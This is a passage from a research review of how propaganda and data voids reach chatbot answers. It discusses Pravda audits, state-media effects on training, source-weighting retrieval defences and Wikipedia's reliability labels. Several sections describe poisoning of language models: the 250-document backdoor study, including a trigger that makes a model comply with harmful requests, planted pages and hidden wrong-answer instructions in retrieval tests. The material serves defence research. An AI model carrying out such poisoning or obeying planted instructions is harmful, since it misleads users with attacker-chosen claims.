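| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Yes-or-no questions, some obscure | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Neutral and leading questions about state falsehoods | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
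| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned operation | Served the operation's purpose | 16.6% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

GDI's 70% includes careful answers like Claude's about Volnoye. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested or false claims. Those are still high rates for recent models. GDI didn't ask comparable questions about well-covered subjects, so its figures don't isolate the effect of a void, but they do suggest that chatbots are weakest in voids. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools were more often inaccurate when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse.

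### Changing what the model retrieves

To find out whether a source causes an answer, researchers have to change the source and keep the question the same. GDI did this in a small test that gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. Claude's search results included at least one of those sites in 30 cases without the list and in one case with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other).

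The test had so few answers that it could have missed a moderate effect from the list. But the result suggests that the number of bad links a filter removes may be a poor measure of how well it works. The same claim can reach the model through a site that isn't on the list, or the model may accept the assumption in a leading question.

In a larger experiment, described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models, in the languages of the countries involved, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and gave them articles from those countries' state media. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they were given. The shift was strongest when the articles came from a state's English-language outlets, which mainly address foreigners.

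The researchers also measured how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia. State media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result means little because the answers were scored against Wikipedia. The shift towards each country's own claims is much better evidence that retrieved pages can change an answer, at least in the 2024 models tested. It doesn't show how often a real search would return such pages, since the researchers chose what the models could retrieve.

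### Looking for propaganda in a training archive

Until recently there was little evidence about whether Pravda's articles were reaching training data. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published an audit of Common Crawl that others could repeat for any suspect publisher.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* looked up the known addresses of Pravda pages in Common Crawl's public index. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

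Developers filter what they take from the archive, so the second step tests a finished model for traces of a text. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it is given and has not been trained as a chatbot. They gave it the first sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest.

The model completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The researchers then tested text from Reliable Russian News, a site that belongs to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger. The archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the text.

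Repetition is the most likely reason for the difference. A model is more likely to memorise a passage it has seen many times, and some corpora keep repeated copies. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles, or 58 million without repeats, in the FineWeb corpora, which remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Meta's filters may also have removed the Doppelgänger site, or the model may have learned from its pages without being able to recite them. The completion test can therefore show that a text was in the training data but can't rule it out.

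So far, the audit provides little evidence about Pravda itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Someone would need to repeat the test on a newer base model, preferably one with a published training corpus that they could search directly.

A model can also recite a text without believing it. Being able to complete a dictator's speech doesn't mean a model has adopted the dictator's politics, and a model that can recite the laboratory story might still call it false if asked. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" fairly describes what the data contains, but it goes beyond the evidence if taken as a claim about what models tell their users.

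A better test of belief is to ask models about propaganda claims while they can't search the web. An Estonian benchmark does this in English, Estonian and Russian, and recent Claude models took six of its top ten places (*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026)). These answers reflect both the web text a model learned from and the training developers did afterwards. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compares four models built on the same base and then adapted for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian unexpectedly resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian rejected it most firmly.

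Some developers already filter their training data despite the limited evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing Pravda's domains and other sites under EU sanctions. It cites NewsGuard's one-third figure among its reasons, although that audit didn't measure the effect of training. The filter is easy to apply, so it may be sensible anyway.

### What the 250-document study tested

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that 250 planted documents can be enough to poison a model. DFRLab also cites this finding, and takes it to mean that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of highly capable models. If that applied to political claims, Pravda's 40,000 archived pages would be far more than enough.

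The experiments tested a narrower effect called a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. Besides the gibberish experiment, one made the model switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Another poisoned a later stage of training so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. None tested changing what a model says about a factual or political question.

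The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the main training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they leave open whether planting more complex behavior would take more documents. When they continued training on clean text, the switch to German gradually became less reliable. DFRLab's view that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for this kind of poisoning.

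Another reason to doubt that 250 documents would change a political belief is that other pages may contradict them. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts the planted documents, but many pages debunk the story about American laboratories in Ukraine. The number of planted documents needed might therefore depend on the number of credible pages on the subject, which is the $y$ in the ratio above. If so, a few hundred pages might be enough to make a model repeat an invented event in a village that no newspaper covers. It would be useful to test this, which no one has done.

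### Training on state media

The best evidence that training text changes a model's political answers comes from ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues found material coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training corpora. According to Li and colleagues' summary, models became more favorable to the Chinese government when the researchers trained them further on this material. Models also gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. NPR reports that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom.

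The extra training shows cause and effect, but the material was more concentrated than it would be in a normal corpus. The comparison between languages uses models as companies released them, but Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state control. Together, the two findings make it likely that a government can shift a model's answers by dominating what people publish in a language. That takes years of control over a country's press, which is very different from setting up 150 websites.

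A government can dominate web text much more easily in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues found that state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in each English crawl. The share was 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In both languages, government-controlled outlets supplied nearly 60% of the state media pages.

Credible publishers can also make a void worse by blocking crawlers. Among state media pages in English crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The size of the rise depends partly on how one classifies the outlets, and with labels from 2022 the share rose from 33% to 82%. It rose steeply after mid-2024, mainly because independent broadcasters stopped letting crawlers copy their sites while most controlled ones still allowed it. Removing every controlled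 outlet from an English corpus would take out very little text, but in Uyghur the same filter would remove about a tenth of all pages, and a developer would have few others to replace them.

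## Does weighting sources by reliability protect a model?

A developer who can't give up a tenth of all Uyghur pages could assign those pages a low source weight instead of removing them. Researchers have tested this mostly in retrieval, where changing a weight takes seconds and affects the next answer.

### How a weight changes a search

A typical retrieval system turns the question and each page into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. The result, called similarity, is close to 1 when the page and the question are about the same thing. It says nothing about whether the page is true. The simplest correction is to multiply it by a source weight:

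$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \text{source weight}$$

Suppose someone asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. A user's forum post has a similarity of 0.85 to the question, and a government health page has 0.60. Without weights, the post ranks first. If users' posts have a weight of 0.40 and government pages 0.90, the post scores 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 and the government page scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the government page ranks first.

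If the same text appears on a site that the system misclassifies as an established news outlet, with a weight of 0.75, it scores 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64 and again ranks first. The formula only helps if the system classifies the publisher correctly, and propagandists have an incentive to disguise what kind of publisher they are.

### A test on health documents

The weights in this example come from *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026), which tested the formula in July 2026. The researchers chose the weights by judgment, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Their collection had 120 health documents, including 10 misleading ones that they wrote to match the test questions closely and labelled as users' posts or AI-generated text. For each of 10 questions, the system found the 15 most similar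 documents, applied the weights and kept the top five.

| Share of the top five | Similarity alone | With source weights |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Planted documents | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Across the top five results for ten questions, the number of relevant documents rose from 24 to 36 out of 50, but the number of planted documents fell only from 16 to 14. Four questions lost one planted document each, two gained one each, and four had the same number as before. Every question still had at least one planted document in its top five.

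Relevance improved much more than safety partly because the study counted any document on the right subject as relevant, regardless of its source. The on-topic documents in this collection seem to have come mostly from highly weighted sources, so the weights pushed out off-topic pages. The weights had less effect on the planted documents, which were designed to match the questions. With weights, at least one question got a perfect relevance score. Since every top five contained at least one planted document, either the relevance measure counted some of those as relevant or the score came from a run without them.

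The system also returns five pages however poor the candidates are. If only three of the 15 candidates come from good sources, two low-rated pages will get in, and the weights help determine which ones. For example, an honest page from an unknown source (weight 0.35) with a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.29, while a planted user post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.32 and ranks higher. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that something like this happened with the two questions that got worse. A developer could set a minimum score, but the system would then sometimes return fewer than five pages, or none.

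A net change of two documents could easily be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance. The test also favoured the defence, because every planted document had an accurate, low reliability rating. When the researchers gave planted documents higher ratings, the weights suppressed them less.

On four of the questions, weights that differed by at most 0.25 raised relevance only from 0.50 to 0.55, while a spread of 0.65 raised it to 0.80. These results suggest that if Wikipedia's labels were converted into weights, the weights would have to differ widely to have much effect.

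A system could also learn its weights. The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when its documents lead to a correct answer and lowers it after an error. This requires knowing the correct answers, and a site could earn a high weight by publishing accurate football scores for a year, then publish a false story about a scandal.

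### Fake products in real search results

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, ran a larger test with results from a live search engine. They saved the pages found for 225 products and replaced the most prominent brand in the top three pages with an invented one. The 12 commercial and open models they tested recommended the invented brand in an average of 42.7% of answers. Reordering the pages by credibility helped every model but removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations.

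One reason may be that users had written the top page in more than half of the searches. Such a page ranks well because of the site that hosts it, but anyone with an account can write the text. A reliability label for the whole site would have the same flaw unless users' contributions were rated separately.

A single planted page fooled the most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it ranked first, but in any lower position it fooled the six open models only 1–4% of the time. The health study counted planted pages in the top five, so it could understate the value of weights that move a planted page from first place to fourth.

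### Scoring statements instead of documents

A weight for a whole document is crude, since a bad page can contain true statements. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, published in August, weight individual statements. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for giving a model retrieved documents.) One language model breaks each document into short statements, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934", and another rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the statements by

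$$R = \alpha \times \text{similarity} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{credibility}$$

where $\alpha = 0.4$ worked best. It links the top statements into chains, because the test questions take several steps to answer.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three standard sets, with supporting documents from Wikipedia, and added one planted document per question that argued for a wrong answer. They scored credibility in two ways. In the "ideal" setting, every Wikipedia document got 10 and every planted document got 1. In the other, a language model judged credibility. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

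| Condition | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, nothing planted | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval, one planted document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG, model-generated scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG without its scoring step | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |

The last three rows also had one planted document per question. They cover the version of the system that gives the model the statements instead of their source documents.

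The ideal scores identify the planted documents, so a developer who had these scores could delete those documents. The scores also assume that Wikipedia's text is credible, so the test can't show what happens when an article is wrong. Jiang and colleagues present this setting as an upper limit.

The system did 10 to 16 percentage points worse with model-generated scores than with ideal ones. The last two rows show that model-generated scores were hardly better than none. Most of the system's gain over ordinary retrieval when it used model-generated scores must therefore have come from extracting and linking statements, not from judging them. A stronger model might judge much better, but it would still struggle with an invented event it had never read about. A publisher's record is useful there because it comes from outside the model. Better scores, from Wikipedia's labels or anywhere else,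 could improve the results in this test by at most about 10 to 16 points.

### A guarantee, and what it requires

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for a group of pages that agree with one another. Suppose a search about the health minister returns ten pages. Eight say the minister resigned because of illness, and two repeat the bribery story.

1. A language model answers the question ten times, using one page each time.
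2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest group of pages with no contradictions inside it, which here is the eight honest ones. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The language model writes the final answer from that group alone.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen group will very probably contain no planted page if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. With a perfect checker, the method works whenever fewer than half the pages are planted.

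"Accurate enough" is a demanding condition. Let $m$ be the number of honest pages, $\epsilon_1$ the rate at which the checker sees a contradiction between two honest pages, and $\epsilon_2$ the rate at which it misses one between an honest page and a planted page. The theorem requires

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718, $\mu$ is a constant below ½ and $\delta$ is a small positive constant. With eight honest pages out of ten, and $\mu$ close to ½, the checker may raise a false alarm for about 6% of honest pairs at most and miss about 14% of real contradictions. With 40 honest pages out of 50, the limit on false alarms falls to about 1%. So the checker has to improve as the number of pages grows, even though the promise is strongest for large numbers. The checker in the study was about 91% accurate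 on an ordinary test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure exactly the same errors, but they give little reason to think that it meets the conditions.

The method still did well in experiments. The researchers tested it on questions about current events, with instructions to answer wrongly hidden in one of ten pages. When that page ranked first, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 77% to 49% without the method and from 76% to 70% with it. When the page ranked last, accuracy with the method stayed at 76%.

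Data voids are a bigger problem for this approach than checker errors. The guarantee holds when up to one fifth of the pages are planted, but in a void, a network that copies a story to 150 sites could supply most of the pages a search returns. The propaganda would then be the largest consistent group, and the method would discard the honest pages for disagreeing with it. Honest pages also sometimes disagree with each other. When Luo and Chen tried two consensus filters on product recommendations, the filters suppressed between 52% and 79% of the legitimate ones.

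Publisher labels could help with the voids. ReliabilityRAG normally uses search rank to measure reliability, but a version for larger searches accepts a weight for each page and draws small samples of pages in proportion to the weights. Suppose 30 of 50 pages are planted and the other 20 are honest. If Wikipedia's editors have rejected the sites that host the planted pages, and those pages get a weight of 0.1 while the rest get 1, the planted share of the draws falls from 60% to 3/23, or 13%. If those sites are too new to have labels, the planted share stays at 60%.

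### Whether models discount poor sources by themselves

These protections would be unnecessary if models already gave less weight to unreliable publishers. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans held some opinion in 1973, then told each model that a named news site gave a different figure and asked again. A model that weighs its sources by reliability should change its answer more when the site is reliable.

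The models barely weighted sources by reliability. Over nearly 670,000 trials with 132 news sites, the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for a site's popularity. The reliability scores were the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, did no better than the older ones. The results were similar when the researchers presented the claim to two of the models as a web search result.

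The models did not make full use of what they had learned about the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate a site first, their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.41. Asking for a rating also made the models weigh sources somewhat better, but the correlation between those weights and the experts' scores rose only to 0.09. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read images also judge news brands, and describes how someone could exploit those judgments to launder or suppress content.

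A developer could instead have a model give each source an explicit score. *AuthorityBench* (2026) includes a filter in which a model scores web addresses for authority from 0 to 9. The instructions include "public recognition" as part of authority, so this filter may also favor popular sites over careful ones.

Models do respond to explicit credibility scores. As a simple comparison with their full system, Jiang and colleagues wrote each document's score into the prompt. With ideal scores, this raised Llama 3 8B from 19.3% to 48.4% on HotpotQA, most of the way to the full system's 53.4%. A model that ignores a website's name may therefore still use a plain statement that the site has a bad record. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use Wikipedia's labels, because they turn a site's name into a verdict on its reliability.

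### Showing a model where its training pages came from

Weighting sources changes how often a page appears in training, but it doesn't add information about who published the page. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added that information in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each page for the first 90% of training. The model uses the address as context but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training uses plain pages so that the finished model also works without addresses.

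A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A model trained without it scored 55.7 after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data to reach the same score.

The average was still 56.7 when the researchers replaced every address with a random string, so the gain didn't depend on prior knowledge of the publishers. The model only needed labels showing which pages shared an address. Gao and colleagues suggest that it might have learned which groups of pages were useful, or might just have organised the material better without distinguishing useful groups from others. They don't choose between these explanations.

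The finished model did associate web addresses with different kinds of text. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The address in a prompt can therefore affect how well the model answers, but the test didn't measure whether the model was less influenced by claims on 4chan's pages during training.

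A short list of publishers might also capture only part of the benefit. MeCo did worse when the researchers kept the addresses of only the most common sites (42% of the text in one version, 65% in another) and marked the rest "unknown". Source information can do harm as well. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained on artificial languages were worse at identifying the type of text from a short prompt if they had been given such information in training.

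### Whether a model can learn whom to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested belief more directly. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement identifying an alias began with one of two tags, also meaningless strings. The training text included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers were always consistent with the statements that had one tag and never with those that had the other.

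The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions or answers. All the new statements were correct, so only the tags differed. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. It had learned from the first set of documents to rely more on statements with that tag in the second, although the training procedure included no instruction to do so. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

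Two details are troubling for a developer worried about poisoning. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time instead of always, the model absorbed false statements with that tag more readily than true statements with the unreliable tag. An attacker who got a few pages onto a trusted site would therefore benefit from the site's record. On one type of question, the model did best with statements whose tag it had never seen before, even better than with the reliable tag. If real training worked like that, a new propaganda site would start out more trusted than an established newspaper. The researchers couldn't explain this result, and it disappeared when they trained the model on both sets of statements together.

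These were toy data, and later work gives less reason to expect the effect in practice. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested ways to make models believe false facts by training them on invented documents. The researchers had Claude rewrite the documents so that the people and institutions in them seemed more or less credible, and this had no strong effect on what the models believed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the beliefs somewhat. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the false fact directly.

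The two studies are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples that showed how reliable each tag was, whereas the later study relied on what the models had already learned about credible institutions. A developer who wants a model to treat deprecated publishers as unreliable would probably have to train it explicitly to do so, and nobody has yet shown that this works on ordinary web pages.

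### Testing Wikipedia's labels as weights

No published study appears to have used Wikipedia's reliability labels to weight sources in retrieval or training. Triedman and Mantzarlis applied the labels to Grokipedia, but only to audit its citations. The closest thing to a filter is in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a Japanese project that accepts evidence from only 1,397 domains. It chose 322 of them because Japanese Wikipedia's articles on politics, incidents, disasters and elections had cited them at least twice, not because editors had rated them reliable. The project used the list to build a test for fact-checking systems and did not measure whether the filter made answers more accurate.

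A proper test in retrieval would start with questions whose answers independent fact-checkers had settled without seeing the labels. Half should concern well-covered subjects and half data voids. The researchers would save real search results for each question, as Luo and Chen did, and add false pages in three places: on a deprecated site, on a new site with no label, and in the users' section of a well-rated site. The same model would then answer every question under several conditions:

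- no source weights
- weights from Wikipedia's labels
- the same weights shuffled at random among the labelled sites
- weights from another rater, such as NewsGuard

The most important comparison is with randomly shuffled weights. If they work as well as the real ones, the benefit comes from thinning out the results, not from the editors' judgment. They would also give a rough idea of the damage from bad weights, such as those taken from a community captured by a faction, though a faction's errors would be deliberate rather than random.

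Unlisted sites also need a weight, and it may matter most because most sites are unlisted. With a weight of 0.5, a new propaganda site with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.43 and ranks above a fully trusted page with a similarity of 0.40. A weight of 0.1 puts the propaganda site below the trusted page, but it also lowers the score of every honest local newspaper that editors have never discussed. The researchers should try several values and report the share of search results that had any label.

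Studies of source weighting should count both false answers and correct answers that the model loses because of the weights. Counting bad links isn't enough, since GDI's exclusion list removed nearly all of them without clearly changing the answers. The health study had ten questions, but a study would need about 900 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false answers from 20% to 15%, or fewer if it compared answers to the same questions across conditions.

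The training version would need several small models, perhaps the size of MeCo's, that differed only in how often each publisher's pages appeared in their training data. The researchers would invent events that no real page mentions, plant reports of them under addresses with different labels, and ask the trained models about the events with search turned off. They could run the tests with and without a content-quality classifier to see whether the labels catch anything that the classifier misses. In another model's training data, each page would begin with its publisher's label instead of its address. Some of the planted reports should carry a false "generally reliable" label, because the toy experiments suggest that those would influence the model most.

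## How much of the web can volunteers judge?

Most sites in any such test would be unlisted, because Wikipedia's editors have rated only a tiny share of the websites they cite. D'Ignazi and colleagues copied the perennial sources list in March 2023 and found 1,193 domains on it. They also collected the full edit histories of about 84,000 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, and of the same articles in other languages. Editors had cited 376,566 different domains in those articles, and the number of domains on the list is about 0.3% of that.

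Most of the 1,193 verdicts were negative. Editors had blacklisted 569 domains, deprecated 125 and rated 178 generally unreliable. They had no consensus on 137 and considered 184 generally reliable. A developer could use the list to exclude several hundred bad sites, but would have fewer than 200 publishers to choose from if training only on approved ones.

Other researchers got different totals. Baigutanova and colleagues found 356 domains in September 2021, and Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 880 in late 2025. Editors are unlikely to have removed a quarter of the list after 2023, so the researchers probably counted publishers with several web addresses differently.

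People often cite the publishers on the list. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that 22.9% of English Wikipedia articles cited at least one of them in early 2023.

Popular articles are more likely to cite a rated source. Triedman and Mantzarlis studied about 880,000 of them, which received roughly 69% of English Wikipedia's page views, and found that 41.1% cited a source that editors rate generally reliable. But only about 16% of the citations in these articles went to sources that are blacklisted or rated generally reliable or generally unreliable. Some of the other citations went to deprecated sources or to ones on which editors have no consensus, but most of them probably went to sites with no rating.

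### Why a missing label tells a developer nothing

Editors list a publisher because people keep disputing it, so the list was never meant to represent the web. In 2026 a Wikimedia engineer looked up every source in one version of the English article "Castle" and posted the result on Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's engineers track their work, under *Investigate technical feasibility of surfacing Reference Score suggestions within Suggestion Mode*. Thirteen of the 16 references were to sites without a label. Three of these were to UNESCO's World Heritage website and one was to Brill, an academic publisher, and editors have probably never needed to argue at length about either.

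A site can also lack a label because nobody has looked at it closely. In November 2024 an editor noticed that Wikipedia had more than 1,700 links to 45cat, a database of vinyl singles that seemed to be contributed by users, and asked what others thought before removing any. A propaganda site registered last week has no label either, so we can't tell it apart from UNESCO by the missing label.

Wikipedia editors disagree about how much the list should cover. In a September 2024 discussion on the list's talk page, an editor with the pseudonym Levivich distinguished a source index from a list of perennial disputes. People would use an index to look up whether any given site is reliable, while a list of disputes is meant to stop them restarting old arguments. Levivich wanted a list of disputes and thought the page was turning into an index. Several others wanted an index, and one hoped to add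 as many sources as possible.

Some volunteers have built longer lists into their tools. One script mentioned on Wikimedia Phabricator colours 1,800 sources green, yellow or red. These lists can have a weaker basis than the official one. A participant in the 2024 discussion described a guide for people who check new articles, in which a single editor had judged the outcome of every noticeboard discussion with at least two participants. Other editors uncritically put those judgments into their scripts, which the guide's author had not intended. A developer who wants to cover more sources could easily copy one person's opinions and mistake them for a consensus.

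### Rejected sources in other languages

In May 2023, Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues found source-rating lists in only 12 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions, and editors were maintaining only six of them. The Persian list had 14 sources and the French one had no explicit labels, so the researchers had three lists to compare with the English one, on which they counted 1,156 domains.

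| Edition | Articles citing a source on the English list | Articles citing a source on the edition's own list | Domains on its own list | Share of those domains also on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 11.6% | 5.7% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 11.5% | 10.0% | 211 | 17.5% |
| Swedish | 2.4% | 0.8% | 51 | 54.9% |

Neither Uyghur nor Belarusian Wikipedia was among the 12. State media supply an unusually large share of web text in both languages, so a developer would especially need source ratings in them.

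Other language editions of Wikipedia still cite sources that English editors have rejected. The Daily Mail appeared in 181 editions. Russian and Armenian articles often cited Lenta.ru, and Chinese articles often cited huanqiu.com, a tabloid under the Chinese Communist Party. Many domains that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted were missing from the Russian and Chinese lists, or editors of those editions had discussed them without reaching a consensus.

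Some of these citations may be less of a problem than they look. English editors deprecated Lenta.ru only for material published since March 2014, and a count of domains can't separate a 2010 article from a 2020 one. Russian editors may also have good reasons to cite a Russian newspaper for events that no English-language outlet covered. But a developer who trains on all editions of Wikipedia and assumes that editors have cleaned up the sources is relying on work done mostly on the English edition.

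Bad sources may also spread from English to other editions. For each source, the researchers compared the set of subjects whose English article cites it, $A$, with the set whose article in another language cites it, $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ is the number of subjects in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If 100 English articles and 50 Swedish ones cite a website, and 30 subjects are in both groups, $J$ is 30/120, or 0.25. Overlap with English was highest for deprecated and blacklisted sources.

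Copying could plausibly explain the overlap, but so could the kind of site. The sources with the highest overlap included filmreference.com and everyculture.com, which are useful for a narrow range of subjects in any language. Editors cite The New York Times on almost any subject, so two editions can easily use it in different articles.

The translation figures have a similar weakness. Among Uzbek articles that cited a rejected source, 73% had begun as translations, compared with 58% in Hebrew and less than 5% in large editions such as Russian and German. Without knowing what share of all Uzbek articles began as translations, we can't tell whether translated articles are worse than others. AI has since made translation easier, but it has also introduced errors. 404 Media reported that some AI-translated articles contained swapped sources or new paragraphs based on unrelated material.

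### Learning from what editors do

Volunteers also judge sources without discussing them, when they delete a citation or keep it while rewriting the paragraph around it. D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a program to predict a source's reliability from these small decisions. Their method is the main proposal for rating sites that nobody has formally discussed.

The program uses 52 measurements of how editors have treated a website. Many concern permanence, which is how long a site stays cited in an article. If an editor first cited a site 1,000 days ago and the article has included it for 700 of those days, its permanence is 700 days, or 0.7 of the possible time. The researchers averaged these figures over all the articles that had cited the site. They also measured permanence in revisions, because a citation that survives 200 edits has had more chances to be challenged than one in an article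 nobody edits.

In the English climate articles, the best single predictor of a site's reliability was who removed it for the last time. A site was more likely to be unreliable if registered editors, rather than anonymous visitors, usually made the final removal. Twitter, for example, had survived for 56% of its possible time, and registered editors had made 51% of the final removals. Combining these clues, the program classified Twitter as unreliable, as the list does.

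The researchers trained the program on the English labels. They used generally reliable sites as one group, combined the three lowest labels into an "unreliable" group and left out sites without a consensus. The program adds up the results of many simple rules, each based on one measurement. To test it, the researchers hid one site's label, trained the program on the rest and had it predict the hidden label. They repeated this for every site.

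They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of sites the program called unreliable that were labeled unreliable. Recall, $R$, is the share of sites labeled unreliable that the program found.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A program that labeled every site unreliable would have perfect recall but poor precision, which would lower its F1. In history articles, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.69, so F1 was 2 × 0.82 × 0.69 / 1.51 = 0.75. The researchers calculated F1 the same way for reliable sites and averaged the two scores.

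| English articles about | Average F1 | Precision for unreliable sites | Recall for unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Media | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Climate change | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Biology | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| History | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| All five topics | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The F1 score was about 0.80 for English and other large Wikipedia editions and 0.65 for medium-sized ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two groups were equally large.

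These results are good, but many more of the program's flags would be wrong on the unlisted web. About 60% of the sites in the combined English test were unreliable, because the list consists of disputed publishers. Suppose a developer runs the program on 10,000 unlisted sites, of which only 5% are unreliable. With the same error rates, it would catch 410 of the 500 unreliable sites but also flag 1,425 of the 9,500 reliable ones, so only 22% of the flagged sites would be unreliable. A developer would do better to have a person check the flagged sites than to delete them all automatically.

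Editors remove sources partly because of their ratings on the list, so the program may also be detecting the ratings' effect on editors rather than their independent judgment. The researchers tested this by training it on edits made before July 2018, when the list was new. The program did noticeably worse, though about as well as it did in other languages with similar amounts of data. This lower result is probably the better guide to how it would perform on unlisted sites, where editors also have no rating to follow.

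### Where the program goes wrong

Some of the program's mistakes arguably reflect flaws in the list. The program rated ResearchGate reliable in climate articles, whereas editors list it as generally unreliable because anyone can upload papers there. But editors often link to it for free copies of peer-reviewed research, so a developer choosing training text might well prefer the program's rating. Other mistakes are harder to defend. The program gave YouTube a 64% chance of being reliable in climate articles, and it gave Science-Based Medicine, a site with a credible editorial board, only a 20% chance in biology.

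Specialist publishers may generally score poorly because several of the measurements reward sites that appear in many articles. For preventing poisoning, new sites are a bigger worry. In the climate articles, more recently added sites were more likely to be reliable, perhaps because editors had become stricter. The program could therefore rate a new propaganda site somewhat higher for being new, at least until editors had time to remove it. A faction that controlled a Wikipedia edition could also raise a site's permanence by blocking its removal.

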